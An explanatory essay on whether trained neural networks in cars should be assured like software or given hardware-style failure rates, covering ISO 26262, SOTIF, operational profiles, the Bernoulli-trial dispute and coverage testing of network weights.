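# Assuring neural networks as software or as components with failure rates

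## Design faults and random failures in safety standards

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with electrical and electronic systems whose malfunctions can hurt people, such as airbags, brakes and flight controls. The main industry standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It derives from IEC 61508, a general standard written with industrial plants in mind. ISO 26262 is not law in the United States or the European Union, but it has indirect legal force. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that a manufacturer facing a product-liability claim can point to the standard as the state of the art. ISO 26262 assumes that no process removes all risk, so it aims for the absence of "unreasonable" risk from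 malfunctions.

Malfunctions come about in two ways, and much of the standard's structure follows from the difference.

A systematic failure results from an error in design or process and recurs whenever the same conditions arise. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, a bug in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. Every car that runs the program has the bug from the day it leaves the factory. Only a design change can remove the bug, so replacing the computer with an identical one does not help.

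A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform*, a 2014 paper on keeping a car working after a fault, gives the ISO 26262 definition: a failure that can occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution. For instance, a logic gate in one car's chip might get stuck at one value. The next car off the production line is unaffected, and a new chip fixes the problem. The usual causes are wear, breakage, electromagnetic fields and stray particles. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that none of these affect software.

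According to the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), all software faults are systematic rather than random, and so are some hardware faults. For example, a mistake in a circuit's layout will make every copy malfunction.

Design faults and random failures need different remedies. Developers can in principle find and remove a design fault before release, so it is sensible to require a thorough, disciplined search. They cannot remove random failures, because all electronics fail eventually. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) tells customers that they can at most detect such failures and possibly prevent them. However, random failures across a large population of identical parts occur at a fairly stable average rate. Engineers can measure that rate, add it to the rates of other parts, and compare the total with a limit.

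### Grading the hazard

Before applying either remedy, engineers must decide how much rigour a function needs. ISO 26262 expresses this as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). To assign the level, analysts list the ways a function could malfunction, consider each malfunction in a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, meaning how often the driving situation arises, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible for an average driver to control).

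Schildbach combines the ratings by adding them. If none of the ratings is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or any rating of zero, means ordinary quality management with no special safety measures.

A comparison of six safety standards by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, works through a case in which a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a tightly curved motorway exit. The front radar has a limited view, so the system may not slow the car enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The severity is S3, the exposure is E2, and the standard's example tables rate the controllability of losing a driver-assistance function at C0 or C1. The total is at most 6, so a potentially fatal collision gets no ASIL in that scenario. The comparison questions whether there is evidence for such a mild controllability rating, and adds that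 the final level must reflect the worst scenario, which may be a different one. In a highly automated car nobody may be able to take over, so the controllability rating generally rises to C3, which brings the total for the same exit ramp to 8, or ASIL B.

Each hazard with an ASIL gets a safety goal, which engineers break down into requirements for hardware and software. In ISO's airbag example, the hazard is unintended deployment, and the goal is that the bag deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The design might use two independent accelerometers pointing in different directions, each with its own firing circuit, so that the bag deploys only if both circuits close. These components inherit the goal's ASIL.

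### Methods for software, numbers for hardware

From this point the standard covers hardware and software in separate parts. Part 6, on software, consists mainly of tables of methods. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, for each ASIL, the tables list a method as "highly recommended", "recommended", or with no recommendation for or against. In the table on handling errors, for example, graceful degradation (falling back to reduced service) is the only highly recommended mechanism at ASIL C, while at ASIL D independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. Other tables cover source code inspection and structural coverage, which is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions exercised by its tests. Developers may use a different method if they can justify it. The scheme does not require them to show that the software's failure rate is below a given number.

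Part 5 covers hardware and includes numerical targets. The main one is a ceiling on the average rate at which random hardware failures lead to the violation of a safety goal. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, lists the ceilings, and Texas Instruments gives the same values for levels B to D. Engineers often quote the ceilings in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

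| ASIL | Ceiling for random hardware failures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D | below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) | required |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | required |
| B | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | recommended |
| A | none | no requirement |

Levels B and C share a figure, so what separates them on this measure is only whether the target binds. To get a feel for the ASIL D ceiling, imagine a million cars that each drive for one hour a day. A system sitting exactly at the limit would violate its safety goal through a hardware breakdown about once every hundred days across the whole fleet. (Part 5 also offers an alternative method based on classes of failure rate, for manufacturers who prefer not to compute the total.)

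Engineers divide the ceiling among the hardware components that a function uses. In an example from Schildbach, a supplier certifies a control computer at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the remaining hardware in an ASIL D function.

"ASIL D" therefore means a failure rate for the chip in a control unit and a list of methods for the code running on it. The drafters intended this difference. ISO explains that they avoided the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) of IEC 61508 mainly because IEC 61508 states it in probabilistic terms. An ASIL is primarily about avoiding systematic failures and has probabilistic targets only for random hardware failures.

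### The same division in aviation and industry

Civil aviation also distinguishes firmly between random failures and design faults. Safety assessors limit the average probability of each adverse event, with stricter limits for worse consequences. An event of "minor" severity, such as a slight increase in crew workload, may occur with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how engineers divide these limits among hardware items only in conventional aircraft. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous its development process must be.

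DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, states that developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and that safety assessors may not use software reliability rates based on those levels as they would use hardware rates. It also considers published models for predicting software reliability but gives no guidance on them, on the grounds that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote this passage with approval in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software does not corrode or suffer fatigue, and that an engineer who wants a reliability figure for it can only be told "1" or "0".

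IEC 61508 is more permissive. It recommends probabilistic testing of software, and an informative annex tabulates how much failure-free operation would support a claim at each level. The rationale is that the inputs to a program may be unpredictable even when the program itself is entirely predictable. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software, but even they accept that a program, though either correct or incorrect, produces errors as a random process in a changing environment. The standards thus agree on what a software fault is but differ on whether counting its effects is useful.

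### What training produces

All of these documents developed around software that people write line by line, whereas engineers train a neural network on examples. To build a pedestrian detector, they collect many camera images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The network turns the pixel values into a prediction through a long chain of simple arithmetic, which contains adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are more or less arbitrary and the predictions are useless. A training algorithm measures how far each prediction is from the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times across the whole collection. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the network.

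The code that runs the finished network can be short, since it mostly multiplies and adds. The same code could detect pedestrians with one set of weights and read road signs with another. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) observes that the behaviour lies in the weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the code's arithmetic is correct and still learn almost nothing about which pedestrians the car will miss. There is also no written specification of how the detector should behave. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples are the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

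A network is usually part of a larger unit that prepares its inputs and filters its outputs. The term "learned component" covers the whole unit. A network with frozen weights is deterministic in the sense that the same input always produces the same output, whether or not that output is correct.

The National Academies trace wrong outputs partly to the sensors, since a distant object in fog may be ambiguous to any observer, and partly to learning itself. Training data have gaps, human labellers make mistakes, and training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network can also learn the wrong cue. One system built to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Better data reduce such errors, but the National Academies conclude that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for the errors that remain.

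A detector can miss a pedestrian who is in the road (a false negative) or report one when the road is empty (a false positive). Both errors can cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Engineers can usually trade one error against the other by changing how confident the network must be before it reports anything. A lower threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives.

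### Harm with nothing broken

When a neural network misses a pedestrian, the failure is hard to classify under ISO 26262. The chip works and the code performs the arithmetic its programmers intended, so there is neither a random hardware failure nor a coding error. The miss could be called a systematic failure because it will recur on the same image, but it may not result from any particular mistake, since even a good network is imperfect. The standard's 2018 edition states that it does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well a system does its job when it is working as designed.

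A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that subject under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Its central concept is functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The cruise-control radar on the curved exit fits this description well, although NHTSA does not use the term. The radar detects vehicles as far round the bend as its makers designed it to, but the car may still hit the one in front. Schildbach considers such limits trivial or minor for an airbag or a stability controller, but a major challenge for automated vehicles.

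Naming the category does not settle what evidence a manufacturer should produce. For evaluating risk, ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes, and there the choice is again between methods for software and failure rates for hardware. A learned component resembles both. Its errors are repeatable, like those of a faulty program, but its developers expect a certain share of errors before they ship it and can estimate that share on test data, which is closer to how a chip maker thinks about breakdowns. Khlaaf rejects the hardware approach for AI systems, arguing that techniques built for random failures will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a development assurance level and a numerical safety objective for learned components.

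## Whether a trained network can have a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor's figure of "1" or "0" describes a program on its own, according to whether it contains a defect. Every pedestrian detector scores 0 by that standard, because every detector misses some pedestrians. The alternative is to measure how often real traffic triggers the detector's errors.

### Fixed errors and unpredictable inputs

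A network with frozen weights always gives the same answer to the same image, so the set of images it gets wrong, called its failure region, is also fixed. This region is not random, and it is identical in every car that carries the network. Pai adds that an ordinary image network is stateless. Data pass through its layers in one direction, so its answer depends only on the current image.

The network is deterministic, but nobody can predict when it will fail in service, because that depends on when the car's camera next captures an image in the failure region. This in turn depends on where the owner drives, the weather and who crosses the road.

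Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that probabilities are as appropriate for design faults in software as for breakdowns, although the detailed models differ. Design faults are called "systematic" because the same circumstances always turn them into failures. The sequence of failures that users see is still uncertain, because nobody knows when those circumstances will recur. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance behind this uncertainty. Engineers do not know which inputs will make the program fail, or which inputs it will receive.

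Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) illustrates the same idea with an urn full of balls, each bearing the number of one possible input. A ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not. The more common an input is, the more balls bear its number. Someone repeatedly draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The balls never change colour, but the sequence of colours drawn is random, and in the long run the proportion of black draws settles near the proportion of black balls in the urn. For a network, training determines the colour of each ball, and how often each input occurs in use determines how many balls bear its number.

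### The definition

Pai turns this into a formula. Let p(x) be the probability that the next input is x. Let e(x) be 1 if the network answers x incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly. Then

probability of failure = Σ e(x) · p(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

An integral replaces the sum for inputs that vary continuously. The result is the long-run share of wrong answers on inputs drawn from the same mix. Reliability engineers call that mix, the full set of values p(x), the operational profile. The formula gives a probability of failure on demand, so engineers also need the number of demands per hour to calculate an hourly failure rate.

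Pai then proves that this probability is the generalization error, a quantity that machine-learning researchers already use. They define it as a network's average loss on the inputs it will face, where the loss is a penalty for each answer. Under "zero-one loss" the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the probability of an error. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that each input has one correct answer, which may not be true of a blurred shape that could be a child or a post.

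So the safety engineer and the machine-learning engineer want the same number if they mean the same inputs and the same errors, but often they will not. Zero-one loss counts every error equally, so a detector that misses someone far away on the pavement scores the same as one that misses someone in front of the bumper. Braband and Schäbe (2020), drawing on railway practice in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that errors need to be weighted by importance.

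In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) count only dangerous errors as failures. In their example, a car must stop at stop signs, and a learned component decides whether a sign is present. An error counts as a failure only when the component overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. A false alarm does not count towards this target.

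The error measured on a test set only estimates a network's error on new inputs. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) therefore proposes basing the failure probability on the measured error and a generalization error bound, a statistical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs.

### One network with two failure rates

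The formula contains p(x), so a network has no failure probability until someone specifies where it will operate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters by day and 1 in 100 at night, and that two fleets use it. Fleet A, which delivers parcels, has 10% of its encounters at night. Fleet B, which carries passengers around the clock, has 50% of its encounters at night.

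| | Chance of a miss | Fleet A's encounters | Fleet B's encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a miss | | 0.19% | 0.55% |

The two fleets run networks with identical weights, but Fleet A's miss rate per encounter is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, and Fleet B's is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%. At ten encounters an hour, a car in Fleet A misses a pedestrian about once every 53 hours and a car in Fleet B about once every 18.

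Littlewood notes that when engineers speak loosely of a product's reliability, they always mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In the example, anyone who knows the separate day and night failure rates can work out the rate for a third fleet, but this works only for differences that someone has measured. If the third fleet also drives in more rain, the night rate will be wrong for that fleet.

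Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distributions of past and future inputs must be identical, not just similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records contain no such combination. If the combination makes up 1% of the inputs in a new application, the software will fail on at least 1% of demands there, however good its record, even though the old and new profiles differ in only one input.

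No neural network used on roads can literally meet that standard. Kläs and colleagues discuss a sign recogniser meant for public streets in Germany, but a car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Engineers cannot test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues suggest the pessimistic assumption that the component fails on all of it. If the target failure probability is 0.002 and 0.0005 of the inputs will fall outside the scope, about 0.0015 is left for errors on German streets. The 0.0005 cannot be estimated from statistics alone, so they combine data on past vehicle locations with cautious expert judgement. This estimate is therefore likely to be the weakest number in the calculation.

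### What networks add to an old argument

The same reasoning applies to ordinary programs. Ladkin and Littlewood define a program's probability of failure essentially as Pai does, with a function that marks each input as correct or incorrect and a distribution over inputs. Nuclear engineers have used this approach for years. Littlewood reports that the original requirement for the software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. This was relaxed to 1 in 1,000 after an analysis of the whole reactor's safety case showed that this would be enough.

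Unlike developers of this software, developers of neural networks expect errors from the start. According to Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki's *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, designers must assume that a trained model will fail from time to time. The paper also cautions that the estimated error rate gives only a statistical guarantee, and that even an accurate long-run rate may differ from a system's actual error rate over a finite period of use.

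*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly describes a learned component's results as generally "erroneous" by construction, because learning is a statistical process. It uses "fault" only for human actions and choices during development that could affect safety, such as setting all the weights to zero before training. Under this definition, a network developed without faults can still miss some pedestrians.

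The missing specification is a bigger difference from conventional software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests that some perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable". People recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly from examples, so nobody can write a complete test for what counts as a pedestrian. A developer could still use a partial rule, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, to filter out false detections. But without a complete specification, nobody can show that the network meets one, so counting its errors against human judgements becomes more important.

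Kläs and colleagues accept that learned components, like other software, fail systematically. They still defend probabilistic targets for these components because some faults very probably remain after development, and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will become active. Both claims seem right for a pedestrian detector, and neither requires treating its errors as random hardware failures.

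Braband and Schäbe go further, holding that the random behaviour of an AI system's software itself contributes to random dangerous failures, and that the system should be allotted part of the budget for such failures. Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *VEDLIoT* that software faults can no longer be assumed to be purely systematic, because deep learning is probabilistic.

For a frozen network this puts the randomness in the wrong place, as Braband and Schäbe's worked example illustrates. They sort objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measured value with a threshold z. Values for "left" objects follow a bell curve with mean m and spread σ, so the chance of wrongly calling a "left" object "right" is 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. Once the threshold is set, the rule is deterministic, and the randomness comes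 from the objects. (The sample used to learn the threshold is random too, but that randomness ends with training.) Braband and Schäbe's arithmetic still works, and a designer can still give the network a share of a failure budget, but it does not follow that a network's failures will behave like breakdowns in other respects.

Khlaaf rejects the hardware approach altogether, considers it technically infeasible to measure software's safety through random failures, and describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic. That last description does not fit a frozen image network. Khlaaf's point about hidden design problems is stronger. Fleet A's overall figure of 0.19% does not show that the detector is ten times worse at night. Someone has to look for such differences separately, so a failure rate cannot replace the search for causes.

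### The dispute over Bernoulli trials

Daniels and Tudor criticize work such as Ladkin and Littlewood's, which treats software execution as a Bernoulli process. In a Bernoulli process, such as repeatedly tossing a coin, each trial has two possible outcomes, and the probability of success is the same every time, whatever happened before. They accept that a program's output is either right or wrong, but deny that the probability stays constant, and give several examples.

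*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replies to the objections one by one. Its general answer is that anyone who uses the model must first define a trial and then show that the trials satisfy the model's conditions. Examples that violate the conditions show that people can misuse the model, which Ladkin readily admits. The objections have very different force when applied to a trained network.

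Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a counter on each run. The counter cannot go above 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and then fails. Ladkin agrees that these runs are not Bernoulli trials and says that each trial must begin from a known state, usually by resetting the memory. Daniels and Tudor concede that their opponents' assumption might hold for a software interlock (a simple check that blocks a dangerous action) with no state. A frozen image network resembles that interlock in this respect because it has no such counter.

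The processing around the network may well have state. For example, a tracker that waits for several detections before it reports a pedestrian keeps information from earlier frames. For such software, Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. A trial would then be a complete encounter with a pedestrian, and engineers would need to check that the tracker starts afresh each time.

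The best-known example of a changing environment is a program that cannot handle 29 February. Somebody starts it on 1 March 2016, and it runs without fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, then fails the next day. Ladkin answers that the date is an input, so every future date lies outside the observed profile, and the long record never justified any confidence about how the program would handle those dates.

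This is logically correct, but it will not reassure a car maker. Images have no date stamp, but they change over time as new vehicles, fashions and road layouts appear, so every prediction about next year's traffic is partly a prediction about unseen inputs. Ladkin also concedes that software can have inputs its designers do not know about. He describes a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS timing. Engineers know that an image network's input is the pixels, but they often do not know which patterns in the pixels matter, as with the classifier that relied on snow in the background. Of the objections in the exchange, this one is the strongest against networks.

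**Clustered defects**

Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects, so finding one defect in a component should raise suspicion of more. Ladkin does not see the relevance, and the formula does give the same result whether the failing inputs are close together or far apart. But clustering matters when successive inputs are similar, as video frames are, because failures then come in runs.

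Daniels and Tudor think that running a million copies for an hour is not as informative as running one copy for a million hours, because one hour of operation is little evidence about the second hour. Ladkin considers the two experiments the same, or nearly so, once they are expressed as numbers of trials. For a stateless network, Ladkin must be right about the software, since nothing in it changes between the first hour and the second. But road conditions do change, and a million cars on one dry June afternoon sample only that afternoon, so a fleet needs to spread its hours over the seasons and places where it will drive.

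**Hidden triggers.** Some programs contain "Easter eggs", such as the flight simulator that a particular series of keystrokes opened in Microsoft Excel 97. Malicious developers can plant harmful versions. Ladkin replies that if the trigger turns up by chance, its probability is part of the failure probability. Otherwise, Ladkin grants, this "makes for difficulties in modelling". This matters for networks because somebody may choose their inputs deliberately.

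Ladkin and Littlewood also require that whoever keeps the record detect every failure, a condition that may be harder to meet on the road than any of these. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports their colours at random. The reports form a Bernoulli process but reveal nothing about the urn. Similarly, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not log the miss, so another sensor, a person or an accident has to reveal it.

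Daniels and Tudor's alternative is to write better requirements and, where practicable, prove mathematically that the code satisfies them. They report that investigators have never attributed a hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) in passenger service to software developed under DO-178B or its successor failing to implement its requirements. Several accidents did involve software that correctly implemented bad requirements. The record is impressive for conventional avionics, but the approach helps less with a pedestrian detector, whose developers cannot write the full requirement. Refusing all statistical evidence also has drawbacks. Ladkin describes a manufacturer whose industrial sensors have not failed for software reasons in decades. Because the software predates IEC 61508, the standard nominally requires the manufacturer to rewrite it before using the sensors in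 new safety-critical applications, which would replace a proven program with an untried one.

### How far the comparison with hardware goes

A network can have a failure probability for a stated operational profile, but this does not imply that the rest of hardware practice applies to it.

| | Electronic part | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Ages and eventually breaks | Does not age, but its surroundings change |
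| Identical copies | Breakdowns usually strike one unit at a time | All copies have the same failure region |
| Repeatability | A sound replacement passes where the broken part failed | Every copy fails on the same input |
| Repair | Fit another part of the same type | Retrain, which produces a different network |
| Environment | Stress such as radiation alters the rate | The whole mix of inputs determines the rate |
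| Deliberately chosen inputs | Seldom relevant to breakdowns | Can cause failure on every attempt |

A network's failure rate can change even though the network does not wear out as a chip does. According to Pai, the failure probability stays constant only while the distribution of inputs does, so engineers must decide how long they expect that distribution to remain stable. If it shifts, a network that was adequate at launch can become inadequate with its weights unchanged.

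Identical copies of a network fail together, so the pattern of harm differs from that of chip failures even when the average is the same. If one chip in a million fails today, the other cars are unaffected, but if a city introduces a style of reflective jacket that the detector cannot recognise, every car in that city has the problem at once. A second copy of the network would not help as a backup, because it would miss the same people.

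Repeatability helps engineers find the cause of a failure because they can replay the failing input if they have recorded it, whereas a burst of radiation may leave nothing to examine.

Failure rates apply much better to repaired hardware than to retrained networks. A new chip of the same type restores the old failure rate, but retraining may not even reproduce the old network. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, training can produce a different result from the same training data, and changing the data can shift it further. For repaired software in safety-critical uses, Littlewood advises treating it as a new program and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix, because a bad fix could do unlimited damage. A fix may also improve reliability very little. In IBM data that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults in large systems would each appear roughly once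 in 5,000 years of running.

Environment also matters for hardware, but engineers can usually describe the relevant conditions more compactly. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* compares learned components with complex commercial processors, which are also partly black boxes. Under aviation guidance, manufacturers can support the use of such a processor by citing its time in service, how widely others use it and a falling rate of newly reported errors. This evidence suits processors because phones and household appliances contain huge numbers of them, and a fixed instruction set defines exactly how software may interact with them. A network built for one task has much less service history and much more varied input, so according to the white paper, field experience is likely to be harder to transfer.

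The comparison fails completely when somebody chooses the inputs. Pai proposes to include abnormal and disturbed images in the operational profile, so that one error figure covers both fragile behaviour and ordinary mistakes. This is reasonable for dirt on a lens, which has some natural frequency, but not for an attacker who finds an image in the failure region and prints it on a poster. The attacker decides how often the image appears, and the probability of failure on that input is 1. A failure rate from normal driving is no evidence about such attacks, so manufacturers need a separate security argument.

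### Models that sample their outputs

Some models behave randomly in operation. A language model, for example, usually picks each word or part of a word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Braband and Schäbe's phrase about random behaviour of the software itself is accurate for these models.

The only change the definition needs is to replace e(x), which is always 0 or 1, with r(x), the probability of a wrong output on input x. The probability of failure is then Σ r(x) · p(x). *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reaches a similar result by splitting a program at each random step and following every possible continuation, but warns that the number of continuations soon becomes unmanageable. An evaluator who only wants the overall rate can instead draw inputs from the operational profile, run the model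 as it will run in use, and count the failures.

Two models can both have a 1% failure rate but behave differently. One might always fail on a particular 1% of its inputs and never on the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time on every input. Asking a question three times and taking the majority answer doesn't help the first model, but on yes-or-no questions it cuts the second model's failure rate to about 0.03% if the three answers are drawn independently. One successful test of an input is enough to show that the first model will always get it right, but the second model could still fail on that input later. Real models can combine the two patterns, with near-certain failure on some inputs and occasional failure on others.

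Computers usually make these "random" choices with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. If engineers record the seed and count it as part of the input, and the rest of the computation is repeatable, they can replay a failure exactly and r(x) is again either 0 or 1. Memory is a harder problem, because each word that a language model draws becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlucky draw can alter everything that follows. To meet Ladkin and Littlewood's condition of a known starting state, a trial then has to be an entire conversation or task that begins from a blank record.

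## Applying software verification methods to a network

A manufacturer that treats a pedestrian detector as software has to apply the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 to it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked each clause of Part 6 of the 2011 edition to see which requirements still make sense for a learned component. They counted 83 methods serving four purposes.

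| Purpose | Methods | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent faults | Unit design and implementation (10), coding guidelines (8), architecture design (7), unit design notations (4), architecture notations (3) | 32 |
| Find faults by examining the design or code | Unit verification (8), architecture verification (7) | 15 |
| Find faults by running the software | Unit testing (5), integration testing (5), deriving test cases for units (4) and for integration (4), coverage for units (3) and for integration (2), tests of the safety requirements (3) | 26 |
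| Tolerate faults | Error detection (6), error handling (4) | 10 |

Many of these methods assume that engineers have a complete specification and can read the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki estimate what share of the methods remains usable when one of these is missing, giving "highly recommended" methods twice the weight of "recommended" ones. If engineers can read the code but have no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but can't read the code, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

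A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor readable weights. The estimates do not cover systems that lack both, but no more methods can apply to them than to systems that lack only one. At most, about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can be used on the detector.

### The parts that are still ordinary software

Besides the weights, a learned component includes the inference code, which runs the network in the car, and the training pipeline, the programs that prepare the data and adjust the weights.

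The inference code has a complete specification, because the network's structure determines exactly which numbers to multiply and add. Reviewers can inspect the code, and static analysis can find places where it might read past the end of an array. Engineers can test it against hand-calculated answers and measure whether it finishes before the next camera frame arrives.

Part 6 also lists back-to-back tests, which compare a design model with the code made from it. Salay and Czarnecki judge these tests inapplicable to learned components. That seems too strict for the inference code, since engineers can run the same images through the trained network and the version converted for the car's chip and compare the outputs.

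Bugs in the training pipeline affect the weights or the evidence about them, even though the pipeline never runs in the car. For instance, a script that puts the same images in both the training and test sets makes the measured error too low. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to verify their training tools against documented requirements. They also want a check for differences between training and operation, such as a camera angled slightly differently on the production car. Borg and colleagues cite a NASA-sponsored book from 2006 that recommended that developers track the training data, network structure and learning algorithm used for each network.

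### Applying the methods to the weights

Developers can apply software verification methods perfectly and still produce a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. To find that problem, they have to examine what the network has learned.

Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. In the airbag example, an engineer can point to the lines that require both accelerometers to agree. No group of weights corresponds to "detect pedestrians at night", so that requirement can be traced only to the training data. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept training data as a substitute for a specification.

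They propose asking for two things instead. The first is the strongest partial specification that developers can write, for example that moving a pedestrian sideways in the image, or adding snow, must not change the answer. The second is a set of requirements for the data, such as a certain number of images of wheelchair users at dusk. An assessor can trace a data requirement to actual images, which shows that the developers collected them but not that the network learned the right thing from them.

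Salay and Czarnecki would also make developers justify using machine learning at all. "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and engineers could program it with radar or lidar (a laser-based distance sensor). If the car only needs to avoid hitting things, detecting obstacles may be enough.

Inspection works on written code because a reviewer can notice errors such as a "less than" that should be a "greater than". Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer of a pedestrian classifier would not need a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. However, it is difficult to follow how the network reaches its answers. Some tools help by highlighting the pixels that most influenced an answer. This could expose a classifier that relies on the snow in an image to identify a bear, but only one image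 at a time. Other tools generate the explanation a person might have given. Salay and Czarnecki reject these for safety purposes because they do not reflect what the network computed.

Static analysis finds problems in written code, such as unreachable statements or variables without a value, but a network's weights contain no statements or variables. Most of the standard's rules for writing code, such as avoiding recursion and limiting pointers, also have no counterpart in a network. The nearest equivalent to static analysis is a solver that checks a stated property of the whole network.

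Requirements-based testing carries over better, but its results are weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software. Engineers usually divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test a few values from each class and the values at the boundaries. If a function switches on above 30 km/h, tests at 29, 30 and 31 km/h are informative about every other speed, because the code contains a single comparison. Salay and Czarnecki consider this technique directly applicable once there is a partial specification. It helps testers make sure that a test set includes night scenes, but a correct answer on one night scene is weak evidence about the next, because the network may not treat them alike. Testers therefore need many images from each class to estimate an error rate for that class.

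Fault injection means deliberately corrupting data or memory to see how the software responds. Engineers can randomly alter a network's weights to learn how damaged memory would affect it. They can also feed false detections to the rest of the car to see how it reacts. Neither experiment shows which pedestrians the undamaged network misses.

### Full coverage from a single test

For written code, low structural coverage is a useful warning, because an untested branch may hide a bug or do something nobody asked for. For software units, ISO 26262 lists statement coverage, branch coverage, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

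A tiny network shows why these measures reveal so little about weights. Its inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, units that each calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output 0 if the sum is negative:

- The first neuron calculates a − b.
- The second neuron calculates b − a.
- The network's output is the sum of the two, and a value above 0.5 means that there is an edge between a light and a dark area.

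The code is a short loop with one decision. If a weighted sum is negative, the code replaces it with 0. Suppose a tester tries a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The first neuron's weighted sum is 0.8, and the second's is −0.8, which the code replaces with 0. The output is 0.8, which is correct. This one test runs every statement and takes the decision both ways, so it achieves full coverage by all three measures.

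If training had gone wrong and the second neuron calculated −b − a, the same test would still give 0.8 and full coverage. But with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the output would be 0, and the network would miss every edge where b is the brighter pixel.

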